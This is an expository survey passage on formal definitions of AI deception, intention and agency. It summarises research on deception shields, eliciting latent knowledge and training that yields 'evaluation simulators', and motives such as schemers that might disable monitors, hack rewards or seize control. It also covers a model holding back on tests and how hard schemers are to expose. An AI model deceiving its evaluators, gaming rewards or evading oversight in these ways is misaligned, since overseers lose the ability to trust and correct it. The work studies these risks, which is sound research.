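One example is a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S chooses whether to defend or retreat, and T sees that choice before deciding whether to attack. S gets 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one.

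In one equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. T is better off holding back when S defends, because S is strong nine times out of ten. A weak S is better off defending, because it gets a payoff of 2 for bluffing and only 1 for retreating and being attacked.

When S is weak, all the conditions in the definition hold, so S deceives T. S earns 2.9 on average by always defending. An honest policy of defending only when strong would earn 2.8, but it would earn 3 if T were guaranteed not to attack. S would then switch to honesty, so it intends to bring about T's decision not to attack. T acts as though it knew S was strong and would have attacked had it known S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't respond to the proposition that it is strong, and S doesn't believe that proposition.

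The definition also correctly excludes some cases. A submarine crew whose honest message arrives garbled misleads the other submarine without intending to. A tennis umpire who mistakenly calls a ball in causes others to believe something false, but believes it too.

In the war game, this account of belief differs from the everyday one in two ways. First, a strong S has observed its own type and knows that it is strong, but by this definition it doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would have defended either way. Second, T's belief depends on the stakes. If attacking a weak S were worth 10 to T instead of 1, attacking a defender would earn T 1 on average, against 0.9 for holding back. T would then attack and so would no longer believe that S was strong, although it would still put the probability at 90 per cent. Ward and colleagues say that they equate belief with what philosophers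 call acceptance, which means acting as though one were certain. They also acknowledge that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, turned the definitions into a program, drawing on a longer treatment, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. The program checks whether S deceives T about a given proposition in each setting of a game. They used it as a shield during training. S starts with a policy known to be honest and adopts a better one only if the new policy passes the check. They compared this with a path-specific objective, which removes S's influence on T from the training signal.

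In the war game, both methods produced the best honest policy, whereas an agent without either learned to bluff. In the second game, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and T tries to bet on it. S gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten it can gain more by getting T to bet on the next number. S can gain only by influencing T, so the agent with the path-specific objective learned nothing. The shielded agent learned to report the number honestly.

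Sahbane and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept. Checking every setting would soon become impractical in larger games. Someone also has to supply the proposition, so a policy that is honest about S's strength would pass even if it misled T about something nobody had listed.

Other researchers define deception more broadly. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes others to believe falsehoods while pursuing some end besides the truth, regardless of what the system itself believes. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) starts from the study of signals between animals and requires the false belief to benefit the system. Suppose a system built to keep patients calm knowingly gives one of them a false prognosis to prevent panic. If the patient acts on the prognosis, the case meets the three conditions above, but it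 meets the survey's definition only if a calm patient counts as a benefit to the system. The number of acts counted as deceptive can therefore change with the definition, even when the system stays the same.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting honest answers from a model that knows more than its users do. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described and named it in 2021. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) express the problem as a causal influence diagram and prove a limit on what training can guarantee.

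One example is a system that answers questions about the weather. The variable Y, whether the sun was shining, influences measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The system receives these measurements and a question Q, and its decision D is the answer. The developers also see the measurements, but not the sunshine. They can't reward an answer for matching something they didn't observe, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the utility U.

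Friedl and colleagues use one causal model to represent the world and another to represent the agent's beliefs. An answer about a variable is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent observes. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99 per cent accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is false. A referee who wrongly thinks that the linesmen have taken bribes will also sometimes do this, even if the linesmen's reports are perfect.

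Honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. Suppose the agent's observations settle the value of Y, so that a correct model would give the true value a probability of 1. Friedl and colleagues use an earlier theorem that an agent which performs almost optimally under all shifts in its environment must have an almost correct causal model. If the error in the agent's probabilities is below one half, it gives the true value a probability above one half, so the true value is its best guess. It seems, then, that developers can get honest answers by rewarding true ones.

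But the reward comes from an evaluator, who also has to guess. Friedl and colleagues add a node E for the evaluator's best guess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches E. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would consider correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator, because repeating those mistakes gets more reward than telling the truth.

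The paper's main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might accurately label all the training code as correct or faulty, but miss a subtle fault in code designed to hide it. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the engineer's answer. In training, the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that always tries to match the engineer is therefore optimal in training, but it will call the code with the hidden fault correct. If the training procedure doesn't favor some optimal agents over others, it may produce this one. "Training a model to be honest" therefore doesn't specify a single change to the model.

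The paper concludes only that training may produce an evaluation simulator, which is a weaker claim than its title suggests. The proof shows that such an agent exists. Friedl and colleagues then assume that training is indifferent between this agent and the honest one, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Real training might favour the honest agent, perhaps because honest reporting is simpler to learn. The theorem doesn't exclude this, but it does mean that rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself guarantee an honest agent. A developer who wants that guarantee needs some further reason to expect honesty, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback during training.

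Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model and the true model contain the same variables, that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The results that rely on the earlier theorem also require that the agent's decision not affect any other variable that influences its utility. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that assuming shared variables sets aside a serious difficulty, since an advanced system might divide the world into quite different variables. If its model has no variable for sunshine, their definition doesn't determine what an honest answer about sunshine would be.

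Even with shared variables, the honest answer can depend on how a question divides the possibilities. Suppose an agent believes the day was sunny with 40 per cent probability, rainy with 30 per cent and foggy with 30 per cent. The honest answer is "sunny" if the variable is the type of weather, but "no" if the variable is whether it was sunny. Both answers are honest by the definition and reflect the same beliefs, yet they contradict each other.

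### Which motives training selects

Researchers also use causal graphs more loosely, to predict what will motivate an AI model after training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a "behavioral selection model" for this purpose in 2025, and a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains how it works. The graph's nodes are possible consequences of the actions driven by "cognitive patterns" inside the AI model. These consequences include reward and the pattern's influence in deployment, when people use the finished model. The analyst asks which patterns would act in training in the way that most helps them gain that influence.

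Several kinds of pattern would do well. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake. Schemers want influence because it would help them achieve a long-term goal, which could be almost anything. Kludges are bundles of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as telling users what they want to hear or writing code that passes only the known tests.

The post assumes that there is one best way to behave in training, so all of these patterns produce that behaviour there, but they may produce very different behaviour in deployment. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it once this would bring it lasting power. The post applies this to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work. If the model hacks because it wants reward, a more capable model with the same motive could find new ways to get it, perhaps by manipulating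 people or taking control from them. If it hacks because of a kludge, it is less likely to pursue strategies unlike anything it did in training.

The graph doesn't show which of these patterns to expect. They produce similar behaviour in training, so they do equally well at reaching deployment, and ranking them requires judging how likely training is to produce each one. That judgement depends on how the analyst groups them. "Kludge" covers an enormous number of bundles of aims, so an analyst who counts each bundle separately might think kludges far more likely than one who counts them as a single kind.

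Unlike a policy oracle, which describes only behaviour, a cognitive pattern is supposed to be inside the network. But the graph identifies a pattern by what it aims at, which gives no way to find one among the activations or to count the patterns in a network. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* suggests that some motivational structures may not be describable in natural language at all, in which case no list of named motives would include them.

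The follow-up post acknowledges that the model leaves out other influences on motives. An AI system might reflect on its motives and change them, and the post suggests this could be the dominant influence on the motives it ends up with. Motives might also change during deployment, much as human culture has shaped what people want since their ancestors' time.

### Whether behaviour is enough

A trained network doesn't come with a variable labelled "intention", but a behavioural definition of intention doesn't require one. Ward and colleagues offer their definition partly so that people can use familiar words about AI systems without first settling whether those systems have minds. If intending an outcome just means changing one's behaviour when the outcome is assured, a researcher can test for it without examining the network's internals.

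The behavioural definition works better than looking for outputs that seem deceptive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. Anyone judging by outputs alone would call the machine deceitful in those cases, but the behavioural definition does not, because fixing what the user does or believes has no effect on the coins.

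Shkolnikov proposes a related test for language models. Suppose a model playing a stock trader must report whether it made an illegal trade. Denying a trade it made and admitting to one it didn't make would both be false, but only the denial would protect its gains. If the model favours the falsehood only when it protects those gains, the advantage of misleading someone probably contributes to its preference. Shkolnikov compares the scores the model gives to possible next words rather than the words it produces, because a random draw can yield a lie from a model that strongly favours the truth. His experiments used two families of models with public weights. He reports that deceptive-looking behaviour sometimes arose without the proposed mechanism, and that in other cases the recipient's information affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

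He also argues that none of this shows where a deceptive aim came from. A person who reads out a misleading script may deceive a listener, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. In the same way, GPT-4's goal in the banana test came from its instructions. The behavioural definition still attributes the intention to GPT-4, which is reasonable for predicting what it will do under those instructions but much less useful for predicting what it will do under different ones.

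Researchers usually intervene on a language model's situation by editing its prompt, which creates a further difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily modifies a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The edited prompt may therefore produce a different character, whereas the definition requires the same agent in a different situation. The paper also mentions a view that a real belief needs some internal structure that reflects the proposition. On that view, behaviour alone cannot establish a belief.

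Even someone who rejects that view will struggle to run the tests that matter most. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator are different policy oracles, so a behavioural definition can distinguish them in principle. But they give different answers only where the evaluator is wrong, and there the evaluator can't tell which answer is right. Developers can create some of these cases, for example by planting a fault in code and hiding it from the engineer who grades the answers, but they can't plant faults that none of them would recognise. A schemer is similarly hard to expose, because it may act differently only when it has a real chance of gaining power, which developers can't safely give it.

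## Finding the agents in a system by experiment

Calculating incentives or intentions requires a diagram that already marks the decisions and utilities. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to identify these decisions and utilities by experimenting on the system itself. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. Watching the rock block the pipe isn't enough to find this out, so an experimenter would have to change the pipe's width.

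Whether something counts as an agent depends on how much of the system one includes. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, most policies learned by reinforcement learning are not agents once they are frozen after training, but the policy together with its training process is. Kenton and colleagues think this is the right result, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

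*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, gives a rival definition that doesn't depend on how the machine came about. Under this definition, a machine is an agent if someone can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs in a decision problem whose full state the machine can't see. The choice of definition matters for a language model because a developer usually wants to know about the finished model, not the model plus its training. A finished language model might still pass Kenton and colleagues' test if it changes its plans when told that one of its tools now works differently.

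### Mechanism variables

To model changes in how the world works, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable, which they call "object-level", with one mechanism variable that specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. In the clinic with two treatments, for example, the physicians' rule for prescribing would be the mechanism of the prescription.

Kenton and colleagues drop the usual assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, because an agent violates it. If someone changes what an action leads to, an agent changes its rule for choosing actions, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of the outcome to the mechanism of the action. A mechanised causal graph is a causal graph that includes the mechanisms and the arrows between them.

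These interventions make practical sense when the same situation is repeated many times. Suppose an experimenter puts a mouse into the same maze many times, and the mouse learns from earlier rounds. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes the maze for every round and waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle. To measure the mouse's decision rule, the experimenter records what it does over many rounds. An intervention on an ordinary variable changes only one round, after the behaviour has settled, so the mouse cannot adapt to it.

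### From experiments to labels

The procedure starts with a list of ordinary variables and their mechanisms, all of which the experimenter can measure and set. For each pair, the experimenter varies one member, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the distribution of the other changes. If it changes under any setting of the remaining variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from the varied member to the other.

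The next step looks at the arrows between mechanisms, to separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. Take an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V. It is a "terminal" arrow if both of these hold:

- The arrow persists when W no longer affects anything downstream, so V's rule isn't responding to W merely as a means to something else.
- The arrow disappears when V no longer affects anything downstream, so V's rule was responding because of what V could bring about.

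The experimenter removes a variable's downstream effects by changing the mechanisms of the variables immediately downstream, so that those variables no longer depend on their causes. The experimenter has to change the mechanisms themselves because an agent must be able to learn that the effects are gone.

The terminal arrows determine each variable's label. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, a utility if one leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The result is a game graph, a causal influence diagram that can contain several agents. Another algorithm converts a game graph into the mechanised graph, so someone who has already drawn a diagram can work out what the experiments should find.

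Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct game graph, under strong assumptions. The agents must respond optimally to every change of mechanism and must never switch between equally good policies without a reason. Only decisions may have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way. The theorem also assumes that some game over the listed variables correctly describes the system, so it doesn't show that the procedure gives a sensible answer for an arbitrary list of variables.

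### A mouse on ice

In the paper's simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

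If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The same calculation for other values of p and q gives:

| p (goes where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese, choosing right | Chance of cheese, choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
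| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |

Moving the cheese (q from 0.9 to 0.1) changes the mouse's choice, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way (p from 0.75 to 0.25) also changes its choice, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D.

To see whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake, the experimenter can set q to 0.5. The mouse's position then makes no difference to its chance of getting the cheese, and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. The arrow from the mechanism of X is therefore not terminal. The arrow from the mechanism of U is terminal, because nothing is downstream of U. It also passes the other test, because when p is 0.5, the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up, and the mouse stops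 responding to changes in where the cheese is. So D is a decision, U is a utility, X is a chance variable, and the system contains one agent.

This depends on the mouse not switching when both choices are equally good. A real mouse might drift from one side to the other then, and the experimenter could mistake the drift for a response to the cheese.

### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates the reward to expect from each action, and the actor uses these estimates to pick an action. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the action A affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The critic's output Q lists its estimate for each action. The actor's utility Y is the estimate for the action it picks. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when that estimate matches the reward.

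Suppose an experimenter changes how the state responds to actions. The critic revises its estimates, because the old ones no longer match the rewards. If the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor doesn't change, because the same action still has the highest estimate. So the mechanism of S has an arrow to the critic's rule but no direct arrow to the actor's. One terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of Y to the mechanism of A, and another from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of Q. No terminal arrow joins the two pairs, so the procedure finds two agents.

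This result answers a worry that the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised privately in 2019. He pointed out that someone could reasonably draw the same system with the critic as the only agent. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on either, even though in any ordinary sense it is trying to influence both. The experiments rule out this diagram because they show that the action is also a decision.

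The experiments don't determine what incentives the system has, because the criteria in *Agent Incentives* apply only to systems with one agent. They also don't determine how many agents there are. A modeller who leaves out the critic finds a single agent with an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward, and Kenton and colleagues accept that diagram as accurate too. The experiments can rule out a wrong diagram, but more than one diagram remains, so they only partly answer Carey's question about whether to treat a whole learner or one of its components as the agent.

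Unlike the ordinary diagram, a diagram with mechanism variables also shows whether the redesigned recommender's click predictor learned from ordinary browsing data. If it did, there is a path from the mechanism of users' later opinions to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an incentive diagram is reliable only if no arrows point into the mechanisms of its chance and utility variables.

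The procedure makes mistakes when its assumptions fail. If a robot and a human share the same utility, it reports them as one agent. It can also miss an agent. Suppose agent A's action affects only agent B's utility, while B's action affects A's utility. A could still benefit from having a policy that B adapts to, as someone with a reputation for retaliating might. But the procedure labels A's action and utility as chance variables.

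### Where the variables come from

Removing a variable from the list can change the labels of the remaining variables. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three on the list, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the utility if the correctness of the readings is left out instead. Each labelling makes sense as a description of what the designer was doing, but none of the labels is a property of the thermometer alone.

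Kenton and colleagues say they have no method for choosing variables, though they offer some advice. A variable should represent something the modeller cares about, and it should be clear how to measure and set both the variable and its mechanism. A variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another.

*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this leaves out most of the work. Its author found the paper clarifying and had been thinking about how to implement the algorithms. In the actor-critic example, the algorithm receives variables that are already divided into decisions, utilities and chance variables. An experimenter instead has the computational graph of the entire training run, with a node for every step of the calculation. The author wants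 to discover a factorization into variables rather than assume one.

The post also discusses how to carry out the experiments. When the algorithm requires an intervention on a high-level variable, somebody has to decide which of the network's weights to edit, and how. Different edits might all count as the same intervention but have different effects. The post proposes requiring the high-level model to be an "exact transformation" of the computational graph, a formal condition under which the two models are consistent under interventions. A commenter who had co-written a paper on the question with Luigi Gresele and Sebastian Weichwald called this problem one of the main reasons Pearl's framework probably won't be a good mathematical framework for agency.

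The objection is weaker against the actor-critic example than against most others. Programmers write the actor and the critic as separate pieces of code, so an experimenter can freeze the critic, change the simulated environment and retrain the actor. A language model has no separate piece of code for its goal. An experimenter could treat its output as the decision, but would still have to guess which variables might be utilities, and the algorithm can only label the variables the experimenter includes.

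The number of comparisons the method needs is another obstacle. When a reader asked about this under *Discovering Agents*, the blog post that announced the paper, the authors replied that the number should grow with the square of the number of variables. But that counts only the pairs of variables. As written, the procedure may have to repeat each comparison for every setting of all the other variables, and the number of settings doubles with each yes-or-no variable added. According to the paper, more efficient methods exist for experimenters who can make further assumptions.

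The reply also suggested merging variables to shorten the list. According to the reply, merging would preserve whether there is any agent, but not the number of agents or which variables count as decisions and utilities. No result supported this expectation, and the paper warns that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds an agent.

### Variables and mechanisms

The procedure also requires knowing which variables are mechanisms. One commenter on the announcement argued that the formalism provides no way to tell. For example, the recommender's model of its user describes how the user's preferences work, which makes it look like a mechanism, but the diagram treats it as an ordinary variable. The commenter also objected to the assumption that decision rules stay fixed within a round. People can reconsider how they make a certain kind of decision after a single event, and others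 can anticipate this. An ordinary variable would then affect a mechanism, which the formalism doesn't allow.

Another commenter asked what counts as a policy in a physical system. For example, is a spinal reflex a policy? Does an ant's decision to fight come from a representation of a wish to save its queen, and how accurate must that representation be? The commenter doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

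In a reply, the authors' side agreed that the formalism relies on this division of variables, but said that the division can be derived from a repeated game. The paper's appendix does this for an algorithm that repeatedly chooses an action X and receives a reward U. It starts with a graph of two rounds, each with its own mechanisms, in which the first round's action and reward affect the algorithm's policy in the second. It then removes the first round's action and reward from the graph, so the effect that passed through the reward becomes a direct arrow from the first round's reward mechanism to the second round's policy. Finally, it merges each mechanism with its counterpart in the other round, so that setting a mechanism sets it in both rounds, while observing it means observing it in the second. The resulting mechanised graph has a terminal arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism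 of X, so X is a decision and U a utility.

This derivation works well when the same situation recurs, as it does in most reinforcement learning. It still requires the ordinary variables, and someone has to specify which events in different rounds are instances of the same variable. For an AI system that debugs a program in the morning and negotiates a contract in the afternoon, it isn't obvious what a round would be.

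The reply treated the spinal reflex like the thermostat. The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. The ant probably inherits its agency from evolution too, whereas humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. The reply suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in their own right, but did not define it.

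The authors' side also said that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. On this view, the method is mainly valuable because the experiments are possible in principle, which clarifies what people mean when they draw a decision or utility node. A reader objected that the paper repeatedly refers to empirical data and real systems. The actor-critic example supports the more modest claim. Kenton and colleagues found the mistake in Christiano's diagram by reasoning about optimal behaviour to work out what the experiments would show. But they needed to know how the actor and critic work, and reasoning can't replace the experiment when nobody knows how a system works.

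### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two co-authors with *Discovering Agents*, proposes a measure that doesn't use mechanism variables. It points out that the same causal model can be written with or without mechanisms. In its example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is to its left or right and then moves. The *Discovering Agents* algorithm finds no agent when the cheese's position is an ordinary variable, but finds one when the position is relabelled as a mechanism, even though nothing about the mouse has changed.

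Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The analyst picks out a decision D and a utility function. For every average utility that the system could achieve, the analyst finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents with the same goal and different levels of competence. The analyst then selects whichever policy π′ best predicts the system's behaviour and compares its predictions with random guessing. For a single decision with n options, the score is

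E[log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n)]

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. So does a mouse that always avoids the cheese, because the measure also counts systematically minimising a utility as goal-directed.

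The score measures evidence, so it depends on how hard the goal is to achieve by accident. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because many more policies did well. They also computed a score using whichever utility function best explained the behaviour. That score stayed roughly the same, at 34.3 and 35.4, because the agent still headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be pursuing a narrower goal.

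The measure gives a graded score instead of a yes-or-no answer, and researchers can compute it for small environments. But the score depends only on what the system does in the situations it meets, so it no longer distinguishes the firm from the rock. If an analyst treats the rock's size as a decision with ten options, exactly one of which is best for blocking the pipe, the rock gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not carry over to new situations, and suggest that applying it under interventions might help.

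The score also separates ends from means less clearly than the cutting test does. If a decision affects a target only through intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an agent with a goal for next week will already show signs of it tomorrow. But it also means a high score for a variable doesn't show that the system values that variable for its own sake.

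The analyst still has to supply the decision and either a utility function or a set of variables that the utility might depend on. If the set includes the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, since it can count as wanting to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative. If the set omits what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low, so an analyst can't tell from a low score whether the system has no goal or has one outside the set.

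### Goals given to language models

Researchers who test language models usually avoid this problem by giving the model a goal and asking how well it pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They score it as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its capabilities − random performance)

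A model that does as well as its capabilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower using two of the three to five blocks available. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. To find out how well the model could do, they separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, the simulated builder reaches 17 and the model reaches 16, the model's score is 0.5.

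Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

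The method requires a goal, a way to score performance, and a division of the task into subtasks that reveal the relevant capabilities. It also assumes that the model tries its best on the subtasks. A model that held back on them would seem less capable than it is, which would raise its score on the main task. More importantly for safety, a low score shows that a model isn't fully pursuing the goal it was given, but not whether it is pursuing a different one.

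Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, test a model's behaviour and also examine its internals. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a model with public weights, to move through grids to a goal square, and compared its moves with the best ones. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

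Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Because the model reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time, a test that scored only success would not have revealed this. The researchers noticed because they had put the key there and kept track of it.

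Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that try to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and they also predicted some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some of its errors may have been sensible given how it represented the grid. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, like the yes-or-no variable in the three-neuron network. Training a probe also requires labelled examples. Arghal and colleagues could label every grid with the goal's position because they had put the goal there, but they would have no such labels for a goal the model had acquired in training without anyone knowing.

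## When a high-level variable has one definite effect

A probe turns many activations into one number. To put that number in a causal graph, we have to say what would happen if it changed, and sometimes there is no single answer. The standard example is total cholesterol, the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol in the blood.

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as an important influence on heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes experiments in which researchers changed patients' total cholesterol through diet. Higher total cholesterol increased heart disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. According to the medical consensus the paper cites, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so two diets can raise total cholesterol equally and have opposite effects on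 the heart. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines analysed the case in 2004 and called changing total cholesterol an ambiguous manipulation.

### Three effects of the same change

Jørgensen and colleagues give a simplified version with numbers. LDL and HDL vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and heart disease is a continuous score:

heart disease = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise

Suppose somebody raises average total cholesterol by 1. Average heart disease rises by 2 if the whole increase is in LDL and falls by 1 if it is all in HDL.

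An analyst who had measured only total cholesterol and heart disease would instead predict that raising the total by 1 raises heart disease by 1/2. The analyst's model has one arrow, from total cholesterol to heart disease. LDL and HDL vary equally, so among people whose total is t, each averages t/2, and heart disease averages 2 × t/2 − t/2 = t/2. Regression gives the same answer, since the covariance of heart disease with the total is 2 − 1 = 1 and the variance of the total is 2.

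That prediction is correct for an action that raises LDL and HDL by half a unit each. If LDL makes up a share s of the increase, heart disease changes by 2s − (1 − s), or 3s − 1. The effect is zero when LDL makes up a third of the increase, and it exceeds 2 if the action also lowers HDL.

A randomised trial would have ranked the clinic's two treatments correctly, but randomly assigning patients to a diet would show only what that diet does. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that an experimenter could discover the problem without having heard of LDL or HDL. A single diet that raised total cholesterol by 1 and heart disease by 2 would contradict the analyst's model.

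### The same problem inside a network

Now suppose a network has two hidden units, a and b, and outputs 2a − b. A researcher finds that the sum c = a + b correlates with some concept and names c after it. If a and b vary independently with equal variance on ordinary inputs, the output rises by 1/2 on average for each unit increase in c. But raising c by 1 through a raises the output by 2, while raising c by 1 through b lowers the output by 1.

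The researcher will probably do neither. An obvious way to increase c is to push the activations in the direction that the probe reads, which here means adding the same amount to both units. The output then rises by 1/2 for each unit of c, as we would predict from the ordinary data, and the researcher may take this as confirmation that the concept has that effect. But the agreement is partly luck. If a had a variance of 3 on ordinary inputs and b still had a variance of 1, we would predict a rise of 5/4 from the data, while the push would still give 1/2. Even when the two figures agree, we can't infer from them what happens when something else, such as further training, raises c.

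A sum of activations has one definite effect when the output depends on those activations only through their sum. In the three-neuron network that finds the larger of two numbers, the gap between the inputs was such a sum of two hidden values. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) warns against merging variables into a sum when settings of those variables with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

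### Two routes to the same answer

Rubenstein and colleagues turn this into a general condition on two structural causal models of the same system, a detailed one over variables X and a coarser one over variables Y. Each model comes with a list of permitted interventions. An abstraction map τ takes each low-level state to the high-level state it counts as. A second map, ω, takes each permitted low-level intervention to the high-level intervention it counts as. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every permitted low-level intervention i,

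τ(P_X^do(i)) = P_Y^do(ω(i))

The left side is the result of intervening on the details and then summarising. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and then using only the high-level model. For a heated gas, the first route is to work out how every molecule moves and calculate the temperature and pressure from that, and the second is to reason about temperature and pressure directly. The condition holds if both routes always lead to the same distribution.

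Total cholesterol does not have one definite effect on heart disease. Setting LDL to 1 and HDL to 0 fixes the total at 1, and so does setting LDL to 0 and HDL to 1. In the low-level model, the average for heart disease is 2 in the first case and −1 in the second. Both cases count as do(total = 1), and a high-level model can give only one distribution of heart disease for that intervention, so no high-level model can match both.

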